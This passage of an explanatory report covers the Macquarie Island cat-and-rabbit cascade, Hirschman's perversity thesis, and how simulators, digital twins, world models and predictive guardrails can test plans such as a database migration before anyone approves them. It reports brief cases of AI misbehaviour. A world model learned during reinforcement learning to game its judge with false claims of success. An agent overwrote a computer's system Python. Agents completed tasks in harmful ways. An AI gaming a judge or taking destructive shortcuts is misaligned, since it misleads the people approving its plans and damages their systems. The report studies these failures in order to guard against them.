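The table suggests why the cause is hard to settle. In *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*, Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues defend their earlier finding that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down. Dowding, Murphy and colleagues had disputed that finding in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, arguing that the virus failed at the same time. Supply of the virus became irregular in 1999, the laboratory made the last batch in October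 2000, and the vials expired in April 2002, though rangers kept using them until 2006.

Dowding and colleagues also doubt that cats could ever have controlled the rabbits. Rabbits established themselves after cats had lived on the island for some 60 years, and reached very high numbers in the 1970s with cats still present. Bergstrom and colleagues had calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, but 2,000 breeding females would produce almost 40,000 young in a year. Bergstrom and colleagues answer that the cats once had plenty of seabirds to eat, and came to depend on rabbits only after the birds became scarce.

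Bergstrom and colleagues also ran a new analysis of the years 1991 to 2006 that included the number of rabbits that rangers hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. Removing the cats increased rabbit numbers by 46% on one set of counts and 77% on another (0.165 and 0.248 in base-10 logarithms). They put the increase at about 20,000 or 40,000 animals, using the older, lower population estimates. They describe the effect of the virus as small, with a coefficient of −0.00034.

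However, that coefficient is the effect of a single hit, and the scale on their chart of annual hits runs to 1,600. Based on the first set of counts, about 485 fewer hits a year would have raised rabbit numbers as much as removing the cats did. With the second set, the virus coefficient was slightly larger but not statistically significant. The cats were also absent only at the end of the period, and the analysis set the virus to almost nothing for four of those years. With so few years, the two causes are hard to separate.

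Cats and myxomatosis may also have worked together to control the rabbits. The disease blinds rabbits, which makes them easier for cats to catch, and cats may be able to hold down a population that disease has already made small. Twenty years of effective control had let the plants grow back, so the surviving rabbits had abundant food and their numbers could rise faster once control weakened. This is a feedback loop with a long delay. The rabbits then seem to have depleted their food, since their numbers fell after 2005 without any new control measure. Terauds and colleagues leave the cause of the rise open, but the balance of evidence favours several causes, including cats.

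The rise in rabbit numbers was unintended but partly anticipated. The 1996 cat plan mentioned that rabbits might increase, and included money for the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues note that the plan gave this possibility a single sentence and focused mainly on the effect on seabirds. In risk-analysis terms, the planners had listed the scenario but badly underestimated its size. Their estimate depended on a regular supply of virus, and nobody has seen how rabbit numbers would have changed under that condition. When the supply first failed, in early 1999, the cat campaign was still under way, so someone could have revised the forecast then.

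### A second plan for the same island

The parks service then set out to remove the rabbits, rats and mice together. Springer (2016), in *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, puts the funding at A$24.7 million. Press reports presented this as the cost of the decision to remove the cats, but Dowding and colleagues note that managers had intended since 1991 to deal with rabbits and rodents once they had the techniques.

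Helicopters began dropping poisoned bait in June 2010, but bad weather stopped them after they had covered about 8% of the island. The failed attempt served as an unplanned pilot. The project's impact statement had warned that the poison would kill other animals, and enough died to prompt a government review. Searchers recovered 960 carcasses, about 0.93 per hectare baited. Before the next attempt, the team released a different rabbit virus, so most rabbits died without poison in them and scavenging birds could eat them safely. In 2011, the team baited the whole island twice and searched more intensively, recovering 0.11 carcasses per hectare. The service declared the eradication a success in 2014, and the vegetation has recovered strongly.

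Even so, the planners underestimated the harm to the brown skua, a large native seabird that hunts and scavenges. More than 500 skuas died from eating poisoned rabbits, according to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How the brown-skua, a top-native predator, is responding to rabbit eradication*. The survivors had lost a main source of food. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, found that nest density fell from 7.14 to 3.73 per square kilometre in the first three years. Density then began to recover, but the number of chicks per nest, which had dropped from 1.01 to as low as 0.38, improved little. Eradication planners had generally assumed that such effects on native predators were minor, and had rarely measured them.

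### Are surprises inevitable?

Daniel Doak and colleagues asked this question about ecology in *Understanding and predicting ecological dynamics: are major surprises inevitable?* (2008). They define a surprise as a large, unanticipated change in a species' abundance caused by a process nobody had suspected. The whelks fit this definition, but the Macquarie rabbits are a doubtful case because everyone knew that both cats and the virus killed rabbits.

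Doak and colleagues collected examples of ecological surprises and surveyed experienced field ecologists, most of whom had encountered at least one in their careers. They argue that better statistics will not eliminate such surprises, because modellers can't include a process they have never thought of. They advise acting cautiously and adjusting management as results come in.

The survey is good evidence that surprises are common enough to plan for. It doesn't measure how often they occur, because an ecologist who remembers one surprise in thirty years may have run a hundred experiments that went as expected. Forecasting can still be useful. The parks service correctly expected that removing cats would help seabirds, and in 2000 grey petrels bred on the island for the first time in over 80 years.

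### Hirschman's objection

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that people were too ready to believe that plans will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he traced the "perversity thesis", the claim that an attempt to improve society will produce the opposite of its aim. Opponents made this claim about the French Revolution, then giving everyone the vote, and later the welfare state. Forrester's essay is among his modern examples. The claim is attractive because critics can share a reform's goal while opposing the reform, and because they need only a plausible story to make it.

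Hirschman accepted that perverse effects occur but objected that critics treat them as the normal case. Some unintended effects are welcome, and many harmful ones cancel only part of the benefit. Seat belts, for example, can save lives overall even if they make some drivers less careful. He also found similar habits among progressives, such as insisting that disaster will follow unless a reform is adopted.

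The two cases partly support him. Neither plan clearly reversed its aim, though people often say both backfired. Davis found no improvement in Mexico City's air, which is evidence of a futile plan more than a perverse one. Removing the cats protected seabirds, as intended, and the damage was to plants. Both cases are also well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often plans go wrong. Estimating that requires the record of official appraisals.

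Hirschman's objection is weaker against a critic who specifies the mechanism and its size. A critic could say of any traffic rule that drivers will get round it. A more specific criticism is that the ban gains nothing if a quarter of drivers buy a second car and use it every day they can. A planner can check that claim against car prices and household incomes before the rule begins.

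## Simulators, dry runs and digital twins

Mexico City tested its Saturday driving ban by imposing it on residents, but a shop planning a database migration can first try it where it will do no harm, using a dry run, a sandbox copy, a programmed simulator or a digital twin. These methods differ in how much of the real shop they include, and therefore in which of the migration's effects they can reveal.

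### Four ways to try the migration

A dry run lists the changes a plan would make without making them. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes one for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and networks from a written description. The command reads the system's current state, compares it with the description and lists the changes needed to make the system match. The list can go out of date if someone else changes the system in the meantime, so HashiCorp advises engineers to check the final plan again just before applying it.

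A dry run of the migration might include a line like "drop foreign key on orders", which would help an approver who knows that the billing program relies on that key. But if the script copies the orders into a new table and deletes the old one, the dry run may list only a new table and a deleted table. The four-minute lock won't appear in either case, because a dry run moves no data.

A sandbox copy is an isolated duplicate of the real system in which the script actually runs. Engineers can compare the structure of the copied database before and after the run to find the missing rule, however the script removed it. They can also time the lock, although a small copy with no customers connected will finish sooner than the real database. The billing crash will happen only if the sandbox includes the billing program and somebody deletes a customer who has orders. Replaying a week of recorded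 requests would reveal the crash only if a clerk had tried such a deletion that week.

A programmed simulator replaces the real system with a hand-written model. The shop could model its clerks, customers and billing runs, and simulate a year of trading in a few minutes. Someone might delete an old account during that year, but the simulated billing program will crash only if the programmer knew that the real one relies on the rule. The simulator therefore covers more of the shop than a sandbox does, but less faithfully, because a sandbox runs the real billing software, including dependencies that nobody has written down.

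The US National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) defines a digital twin as a virtual model that imitates the structure, setting and behavior of a real system, such as a machine, a forest or a city. Data from the real system keep the twin up to date, and people or programs use its predictions to make decisions that change the real system. The term emerged at NASA around 2010 for a simulation that would follow one particular flying vehicle throughout its life.

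A digital twin of the shop would include today's table sizes and traffic, so it could predict how long the lock would last tonight. It would still miss the billing crash if it did not model the billing program's dependence on the rule. According to the National Academies, the committee that produced the definition heard repeatedly that there is more publicity about digital twins than evidence of their success.

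### What "validated" means

Engineers check a simulator in three ways. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the answer could be, counting every source of error.

The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) explains these with an example about dropping balls from a tower. The aim is to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. Experimenters have timed a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball from heights of up to 60 metres. Without air resistance, the time is

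t = √(2h/g)

where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Verification would include checking that the program gives 4.5 seconds for 100 metres when g is 9.8. To illustrate uncertainty, the example pretends that g could be anything from 8 to 12, which gives times from 5.0 down to 4.1 seconds. The full model adds air resistance, with another unknown number, and the timed drops narrow the range for both.

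Validation compares the predicted times with measured ones, but nobody has timed a softball, or any ball dropped from above 60 metres. The softball's size and density are between those of the other balls, which is some reassurance, but its surface may slow it differently, and the model doesn't account for surfaces.

The National Research Council concludes that calling a model "validated" without qualification is unjustified. A proper statement gives the quantity predicted, the accuracy of the prediction, and the range of conditions in which that accuracy holds, known as the domain of applicability. For example, the shop's engineers might say that their sandbox predicts lock times to within 30 seconds for tables of up to ten million rows. That would not justify trusting its lock-time predictions for a table of a billion rows, or its predictions of whether billing will crash.

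Forecasts are easiest to validate when the same kind is made often. In Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of daily high temperatures were within 6°F of the National Weather Service's forecast for the next day. For a forecast that just repeated today's temperature, the 90% range was 14°F. A weather model can be tested every day, but a plan may run only once.

Carrying out a plan changes the system, and can take it outside the conditions in which anyone has checked the simulator. The National Academies say that a digital twin may need continual validation for this reason, and that a major change to the real system may mean rebuilding the model. If a plan changes a shop's layout, years of data from the old layout do little to validate the twin's predictions about the new one, which are the predictions the approver needs.

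### The fidelity gap

The fidelity gap is the difference between what happens in a simulator and in reality. It first became a research problem in robotics. In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, because real sensors and motors are hard to simulate.

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey of the University of Sussex investigated this with a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. They built a simulation from measurements of the robot's sensors and motors, then used it to evolve controllers that would avoid obstacles or approach a lamp, repeatedly copying and altering the more successful ones. They varied the amount of random noise in the simulation, then loaded the controllers onto the real robot and scored how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

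| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles (out of 10) | Match when approaching the lamp (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured on the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Each figure is an average of only five controllers, which the researchers scored themselves, so the individual failures are more informative. One controller evolved without noise circled the simulated arena by turning exactly 90 degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it strayed from the route and hit objects on its blind side. Another controller, evolved with double noise, needed the extra noise to push its sensor readings high enough to drive it forward. On the real robot it jittered from side to side and barely approached the lamp.

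In both cases, evolution had favoured behaviour that depended on an error in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) warns that modern policies, the learned rules robots use to choose actions, can also score well by exploiting such errors. An AI planner that tries thousands of plans in a simulator and submits the best one could likewise submit a plan that exploits an error, so an approver has reason to test that plan in a different simulator.

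Aljalbout and colleagues separate differences between the two environments from the difference in how well a policy performs in them, which they write as

G = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|

where J is the average score of policy π. The size of this performance gap depends on the policy as well as the simulator. For example, simulators rarely model the drop in a battery's voltage under heavy load. A robot that moves gently will hardly be affected, but one that works at the limit of its motors may fall short of what the simulator predicted.

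### Agreement on scores and on rankings

Researchers measure the gap between simulation and reality by comparing success rates, or by checking whether the simulator ranks the options in the right order. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes a common measure of ranking errors called mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it. It then averages these differences over all policies.

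Suppose delivery plans A, B and C have real success rates of 80%, 60% and 55%, while a simulator gives them 50%, 40% and 45%. The simulator wrongly ranks C ahead of B. Their real success rates differ by five points, so B and C each have a violation of 5 points, A has 0, and the average is 3.3. The simulator underestimates every success rate by at least 10 points, but it identifies the best plan and its only ranking mistake is small.

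*DREAM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a simulator that reconstructs a robot's actual workspace. The simulator ranked three policies correctly on both tasks, although its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points too low. The learned model in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) gave scores slightly higher than the real ones, but they also reflected which policies were better.

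*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared five robot control policies on real robots and in three simulators. The average correlation between the simulated and real rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. VLA-Arena matched the real ranking perfectly when the researchers reworded the robot's instructions, but its correlation was zero when they changed the lighting and image quality. Each combination of policy, task and disturbance had only five real trials, so some policies of similar skill may have swapped places by chance.

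The simulators also differed from real robots in what made the policies fail. On real robots, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most. In VLA-Arena, rearranging the objects reduced it more, and SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects. Someone relying on either simulator could pick a good policy and still prepare for the wrong kind of failure.

### Randomising the settings

Nobody knows the exact friction in a robot's joints, so any single value a programmer picks will usually be slightly wrong. Domain randomisation varies such settings at random during training. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes changes to appearance, such as lighting and textures, from changes to physics, such as mass and friction. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work with the real values, which probably fall inside it.

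*What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026) traces the history of domain randomisation. In 2017 researchers trained a vision system entirely on artificial images with random textures, lighting and camera positions, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to manipulate a real Rubik's Cube using a version that widened the range of random variation as the policy improved.

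An approver can use the same idea to test a finished plan. The shop could simulate the migration with many table sizes, traffic levels and rates of account deletion, and send the plan back if it does badly in too many of the runs. This protects against wrong values for the settings that someone thought to vary, but not against a dependence missing from the model. Unrealistic ranges are also a danger, as the robot that relied on double noise shows.

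### Why rankings can hide rare harms

Suppose one migration plan succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, but the first also destroys the order history once in 1,000 runs. This changes its success rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so it still ranks first in simulation. With 20 simulated runs, the number *A Practical Recipe* used for each condition, there is only a 2% chance of seeing this loss. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 runs, assuming the simulator can produce the loss at all.

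Rare events also leave little data for checking the simulator. The National Research Council suggests using models to search for combinations of conditions that lead to disaster before estimating how likely those conditions are. Researchers have done this for volcanoes, using a computer model to find which conditions produce catastrophic flows and statistics to estimate how often they occur. However, models are least likely to be accurate under extreme conditions.

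### Emulated tools

AI agents use email, bank accounts and many other tools, and building a sandbox for each one takes a lot of work. ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this by using a language model to imitate the tools. The model takes a tool's description and the agent's command and generates what the tool might return. In one version, it also creates situations in which the agent is likely to do harm. Another model grades the agent's safety from the record of the run.

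ToolEmu's original test had 144 cases and 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be genuine failures in the real world. That figure doesn't measure recall, because it leaves out the real failures that ToolEmu missed. An emulator given only a description of the shop's database would return plausible results, but it couldn't reproduce an undocumented dependence in the billing program.

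Real tools also break in ways that tidy tests leave out. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 199 tasks with 22 kinds of added disturbance, each based on a bug report or a published study. In one bug report, a user's typing error led an agent to call a tool that didn't exist. Across 21 models, typing errors and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%. Temporary faults such as timeouts reduced it by roughly 30%, and misleading information about the tools by roughly 40%. Most of the models were small, so the strongest current ones may do better.

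They also tried domain randomisation, training a small model on tasks with altered text and tool descriptions. This closed about 27% of the gap caused by temporary faults, even though the training included no such faults.

### Simulated users

Tests of customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across these models.

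They then asked people to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated attempts, it succeeded 39.0% of the time. Chance may explain part of the first result, since an agent with a 20% success rate will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second result.

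The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. The average difference between simulated and real success was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that relied on simulated customers could therefore approve a plan without noticing that it would serve some real customers badly.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, most of which made its job easier. The simulated users were polite, gave more information at the start and rarely got angry. When GPT-4o simulated the user, only 1% of messages were short, compared with 29% from people. The people were also playing a role, so real customers may differ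 further from the simulated users.

In a small experiment, a prompt based on these findings made some of a model's habits more human, but its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. The shop could similarly ask a few clerks to work in the sandbox for an afternoon after the migration. They might delete a customer who still has orders, which a simulated clerk that follows the staff handbook might never do.

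## Learned models that predict the effects of actions

A programmed simulator contains only the rules that someone wrote into it. A world model learns from records of past actions and their results, so it can pick up regularities that nobody has written down. Given the history so far and a proposed action, it predicts what the system will show next. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, applies the idea to software. In slightly simplified notation, its formula is

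ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o≤ₜ, a≤ₜ)

where c is a description of the system, o≤ₜ is every observation so far, a≤ₜ is every action up to and including the proposed one, and ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted next observation. An observation is whatever the system displays, such as a line of terminal output or a web page. The system's true state does not appear in the formula, so the model has to infer it from the description and the history.

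### A rollout of the migration

To forecast several steps ahead, the usual method is a rollout, which treats each prediction as if it had really happened and then predicts the result of the next action. For the version of the shop's migration that replaces the orders table with a copy, a rollout might go like this:

| Step | Action | Predicted reply | Real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a new orders table | Table created | Table created |
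| 2 | Copy the orders into it | 48,000 rows copied | 48,000 rows copied |
| 3 | Delete the old table | Table deleted | Table deleted |
| 4 | A clerk deletes an old customer | Refused, customer has orders | Customer deleted |
| 5 | Run billing | Bills sent | Crash |

The model's records contain many deletions that were refused while the rule was in force, and its prediction at step 4 doesn't account for the rule's absence from the new table. Its prediction at step 5 is consistent with that mistake, so the whole transcript looks plausible.

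As in a sandbox, the problem can appear only if someone adds the clerk's deletion to the list of actions. A rollout of the script alone would stop at step 3 without showing the problem, even though all its predictions would be correct.

### How errors compound

If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it predicts 20 steps in a row correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require about 99.5% accuracy at each step.

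Errors at different steps are rarely independent, and models with the same accuracy per step can differ greatly in how many whole plans they forecast correctly. A model that is right about 95% of steps could forecast 95% of 20-step plans correctly if it gets every step wrong in the other 5%, or none if every plan contains one step of a kind it always gets wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents on long tasks, describes independence as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to go badly off course, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what triggers the failures.

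*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse predictions get further ahead on CEO-Bench, a simulated company. The model has to predict the company's cash, subscribers, business customers and open issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 out of 100 one step ahead and 69.5 ten steps ahead. Repeating the last known figures scored 90.1 at one step and 59.2 at ten. Most of GPT-5.2's one-step score therefore reflects how little the company changes in one step.

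The researchers then added a false weekly loss of $5,000 to the description of the company's current state. In a model that feeds each prediction into the next, this lowered the score by an average of 11.1 points over horizons of one to ten steps. Their own model, which reads all the planned actions at once and lists the changes each one makes, lost only 1.7. An ordinary program then applies those changes and copies everything else forward, much as a fact stays the same under Reiter's axioms unless an action affects it. Extra training explains part of the improvement, because a less trained version of the same design lost 5.4 points. When accuracy was compared with matched training, the design scored about three points higher on average.

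Another of their tests matters more for choosing between plans, because a forecast that barely responds to the plan can be fairly accurate about the company and still be no help in deciding what it should do. They split one company's history into three futures, under aggressive growth, cost cutting and a control strategy, and gave each model the actions from one of them. A good forecast should be closest to the future that those actions produced. On this measure, two models that worked from the raw history did slightly worse than a forecaster that ignored the strategy, while the new model did slightly better.

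### When rollouts hold up

Rollouts work much better where fixed rules govern the system. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had agents carry out tasks inside a trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. It divided the success rate of the replays by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real environment. The ratio averaged 0.96, 0.91 and 0.92 in three rule-governed text environments, but 0.67 in WebShop, a mock online shop where the model has to predict search results. Starting the simulation with real search results raised the ratio for one agent from 0.56 to almost 1.

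The model's predictions for WebShop matched the real page exactly 79% of the time. If errors were independent, only 31% of five-step rollouts would be free of error, so even 0.67 is better than independent errors would suggest. Many of the errors evidently made no difference to whether the agent's actions worked.

The ratio also depended on which agent was acting. The world model was trained on records of the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was less reliable for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, which took actions that those records didn't cover. In one environment, replacing the records with the same number from four different agents raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81. A shop that switches to a new AI planner therefore has reason to retest its world model, even if the database hasn't changed.

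*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews remedies for compounding error and concludes that several help but none removes it. One remedy is to return to real observations periodically. An approver can do this by approving a plan in stages, provided the early stages are safe to run.

### Judging the fidelity of Qwen-AgentWorld

The Qwen Team released *Qwen-AgentWorld* in June 2026. It covers seven domains: tool calls, web search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop operating systems. Its training used more than 10 million recorded sequences of actions and responses.

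Training had three stages. The model first learned to predict responses by training on these records and on texts about subjects such as law and medicine. It then trained on about 7,000 examples that include explicit reasoning about the next state before the prediction. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded predictions that another language model rated as faithful. A tenth of the reward came from programs that check the answer.

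During the last stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. The team countered this with the checking programs and stricter instructions to the judge. This behavior would be especially harmful in plan approval, where a false report of success can let a bad plan through.

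The model was tested on 2,170 cases from real sessions in which leading AI agents worked on established benchmarks. The judge compares each prediction with the real output and gives it one to five points each for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. Results that follow strictly from the command, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly. Details that could not be predicted, such as timestamps and process numbers, only need to be plausible.

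The larger of two versions of the model scored 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Its base model, without the special training, scored 54.74. Web search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.82, compared with 70.10 for tool calls. These scores are averages and don't show how often a prediction is right. Three different judge models ranked the systems almost identically but gave them different scores.

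An average score can also hide the most important error. If a predicted database listing wrongly includes the lost rule, the judge could give it one point for factual accuracy and five on each of the four other criteria, which averages 4.2 out of 5. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found a similar problem in world models for robots. Some models predicted success rates that tracked the real ones but were wrong about which failures occurred or when. They also often understated how much a change of scene would reduce success. Other errors cause false alarms. *GlobeBench* (2026) describes earlier work on simulators that made up a rule violation and blocked an action the real system would have accepted.

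### Predicting experiments before running them

Machine learning research is a good place to test forecasts, because experiments are expensive and their results are easy to score. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 497,056 logged runs of programs written by AI agents. The model takes a program, a list of installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit, and predicts what the program will print, including any error message and final score.

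On 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time. The match rate was 41.1% for a much larger DeepSeek model without this training, and 28.0% for copying the record of the most similar past program. Accuracy depended on whether the cause of the outcome was visible in the program. The model correctly identified every syntax error, but was right about only 46.1% of the programs that timed out or were interrupted.

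The model's accuracy was 53.3% on three tasks it had not trained on, still ahead of DeepSeek's 42.1%. It gives a confidence score, and its predictions were more accurate when that score was higher. An approver could use the score to decide which forecasts to check with a real run.

About 59% of the training programs had crashed or timed out. Ko and colleagues had records of these failures because the agents ran their programs on test machines, where a crash does little harm. An organization that keeps records only of the migrations it approved would have far fewer failures to learn from.

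Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, asked the harder question of how much a proposed change would improve an AI system. They collected 2,653 experiments from nine research settings, which had used about 172,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. They withheld some of the results and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predict them. Without records of past experiments, its ranking of the changes had an average correlation of 0.506 with the real ranking across five settings. With records from the same setting, the average rose to 0.774. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.628 to 0.729.

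Past records helped far more than longer reasoning. In one setting, raising reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest effort increased it to 0.892.

Records of past changes can mislead when those changes were made to systems with different starting points. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The variant had mostly helped elsewhere, so a simple method that averages similar past cases predicted an improvement of 0.018. But this system already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Claude, working without the records, had predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035.

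These forecasts cover only the intended effect, a single benchmark score chosen in advance. A model that ranks changes well by that score may be unable to predict their side effects, because its training records contain no measurements of them.

### Madapathi's causal systems

Madapathi tested whether knowledge of causes helps a planner avoid side effects, using seven artificial systems in which the true consequences of actions are known. Five systems had 10 variables and two had 20. In each, a variable's next value depends on a few other variables plus random noise, and an action sets a variable to a chosen value. For each variable, the main model learns which other variables affect it and a separate mechanism for how they do so. When an action sets a variable, the chosen value replaces that variable's mechanism, as in the gas grill example.

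The planner chooses among six possible actions after discarding any with an unsafe predicted outcome. In a quarter of the episodes none of the six is safe, so it should defer. Madapathi scores the planner's safety violations as

excess = (v − v_oracle) / (v_none − v_oracle)

where v is its violation rate, v_oracle is the rate with a simulation of the true system, and v_none is the rate for a planner that assumes nothing will change. Suppose those two reference rates are 10% and 30%. A planner with a 15% violation rate then has an excess of 0.25.

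| Model used by the planner | 10 variables, one set | 10 variables, two set at once | 20 variables, one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal, using learned latent variables | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Causal, given the true links | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The difference between 0.25 and 0.31 could easily be chance, since the causal model was safer in only 8 of 15 paired comparisons. The difference between 0.41 and 0.53 comes from only two systems. The evidence is stronger for actions that set two variables at once, which never occurred in training. For these actions, the causal model was safer than each competitor in at least 13 of 15 comparisons. It had learned each mechanism separately, so it could combine them in new ways.

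The same design did worst when it used latent variables, which a neural network learns as a summary of the observed ones. If an action set the third observed variable, the model set the third latent variable, although training had not made the two correspond. The model could predict one step reasonably well but still be wrong about the effects of a new action over three steps.

In an earlier version of the work, Madapathi had claimed that the causal model produced 36 times fewer violations than a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that the causal model had learned no causal links. The old test could not detect this because a model only had to predict that a variable set to a value would have that value. The Transformer had failed because the unsafe values lay outside the range it had trained on. When Madapathi moved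 them inside that range, the Transformer's violation rate fell from 15.6% to 2.0%. A test of whether a model foresees side effects has to place the harm somewhere other than in the variable that the action sets.

The results suggest building a model on variables that actions directly change and that safety conditions refer to. For the shop, these might include whether the rule is in force, how many orders have no customer and whether billing is running. Specifying for the competing models exactly which variables an action sets also made them safer. An engineer can often do this without new training.

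Someone still has to choose the model's variables, and a model that leaves out the billing program will not predict that program's crash, just as a digital twin without it would not. Madapathi's test systems are about as favourable as possible, because the model can observe everything relevant and the systems have the mathematical form it assumes. Even so, a planner given every causal link performed well below the oracle, because it had to learn the strength of each link from noisy measurements.

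### What no world model can know

If two situations give a model the same input but turn out differently, any single prediction it makes for both must be wrong for at least one. *State World Models* (2026) uses this fact to test video-generation models on pairs of cases that start from the same picture but should end differently because one hidden value differs.

A model can sometimes use earlier steps to work out what the current screen doesn't show. In an example from *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026), a user grants or denies an app permission to use the microphone, then returns to a screen that looks the same either way. A model that remembers the earlier step can predict what happens when the user starts recording, but one that sees only the current screen can't. In other cases the history doesn't help, as with the contents of a closed drawer, which Li and colleagues mention. They gave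 their model a full description of the starting state in two of the three environments where its rollouts held up well.

Suppose that 30% of shops with the same visible records have a billing program that relies on the rule. The best single answer for all of them is "billing will keep working", which is wrong 30% of the time. The best forecast from those records is a 30% chance of a crash at each shop. Reading each billing program's code would show which shops are at risk, while more records of the same kind would only make the 30% figure more precise.

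Unlike hidden state, the outcome of a chance event cannot be determined by inspection beforehand. Ko and colleagues found programs in their logs that timed out in one run and finished cleanly in another. A model can learn how often this happens but cannot predict which result the next run will give.

There is also no fast way to predict correctly, for every program, whether it will finish within an hour, even when the model has the full program and chance plays no part. Given any fast predictor, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on itself and then does the opposite, stopping at once if the prediction is "too slow" and idling for two hours if it is "in time". The predictor would be wrong about this program in either case.

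An ordinary program's running time is often roughly predictable from the amount of data and the speed of the machine. But a script that repeats a step until no duplicate records remain may take seconds or hours, depending on how the duplicates are linked, and there may be no way to find out which without doing much of the work.

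## Blocking actions because of their predicted consequences

A predictive guardrail blocks an action, or returns it for revision, because of the consequences a model predicts. A reactive check evaluates only the action itself and the current state of the system. It would probably allow the shop's migration, because the script is valid and does what the user asked. A predictive guardrail could stop the migration if its model predicted that a later deletion would leave orders without a customer.

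*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up a Python project. The project's requirements didn't mention a virtual environment, which keeps one project's software separate from the rest of the computer, so the agent changed the computer's own version of Python. The project could then run, but package managers and essential services depended on the old version, and repairing them could mean reinstalling the system. A reactive check would probably have approved the change because it fixed the immediate problem.

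Reactive checks also miss harm that is visible at the time. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks where a careless shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, and the agent could do this by deleting unrelated browsing history too. The agent completed 17 tasks harmfully without a guard and 15 with the best reactive guard. The guard made one harmful run safe and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

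### How SafePred works

SafePred guards agents that operate a computer through its ordinary interface. A language model first extracts rules from safety documents, merges duplicates and adds a general rule that every action should serve the user's task.

Each time the agent proposes an action, a language model acts as the world model. It receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the rules, the agent's plan and its most recent steps. It predicts in words how the screen will change and how the action will affect the rest of the task, including whether it could cause something irreversible. It makes the long-term prediction in one go instead of simulating each later step, because errors build up from one predicted step to the next.

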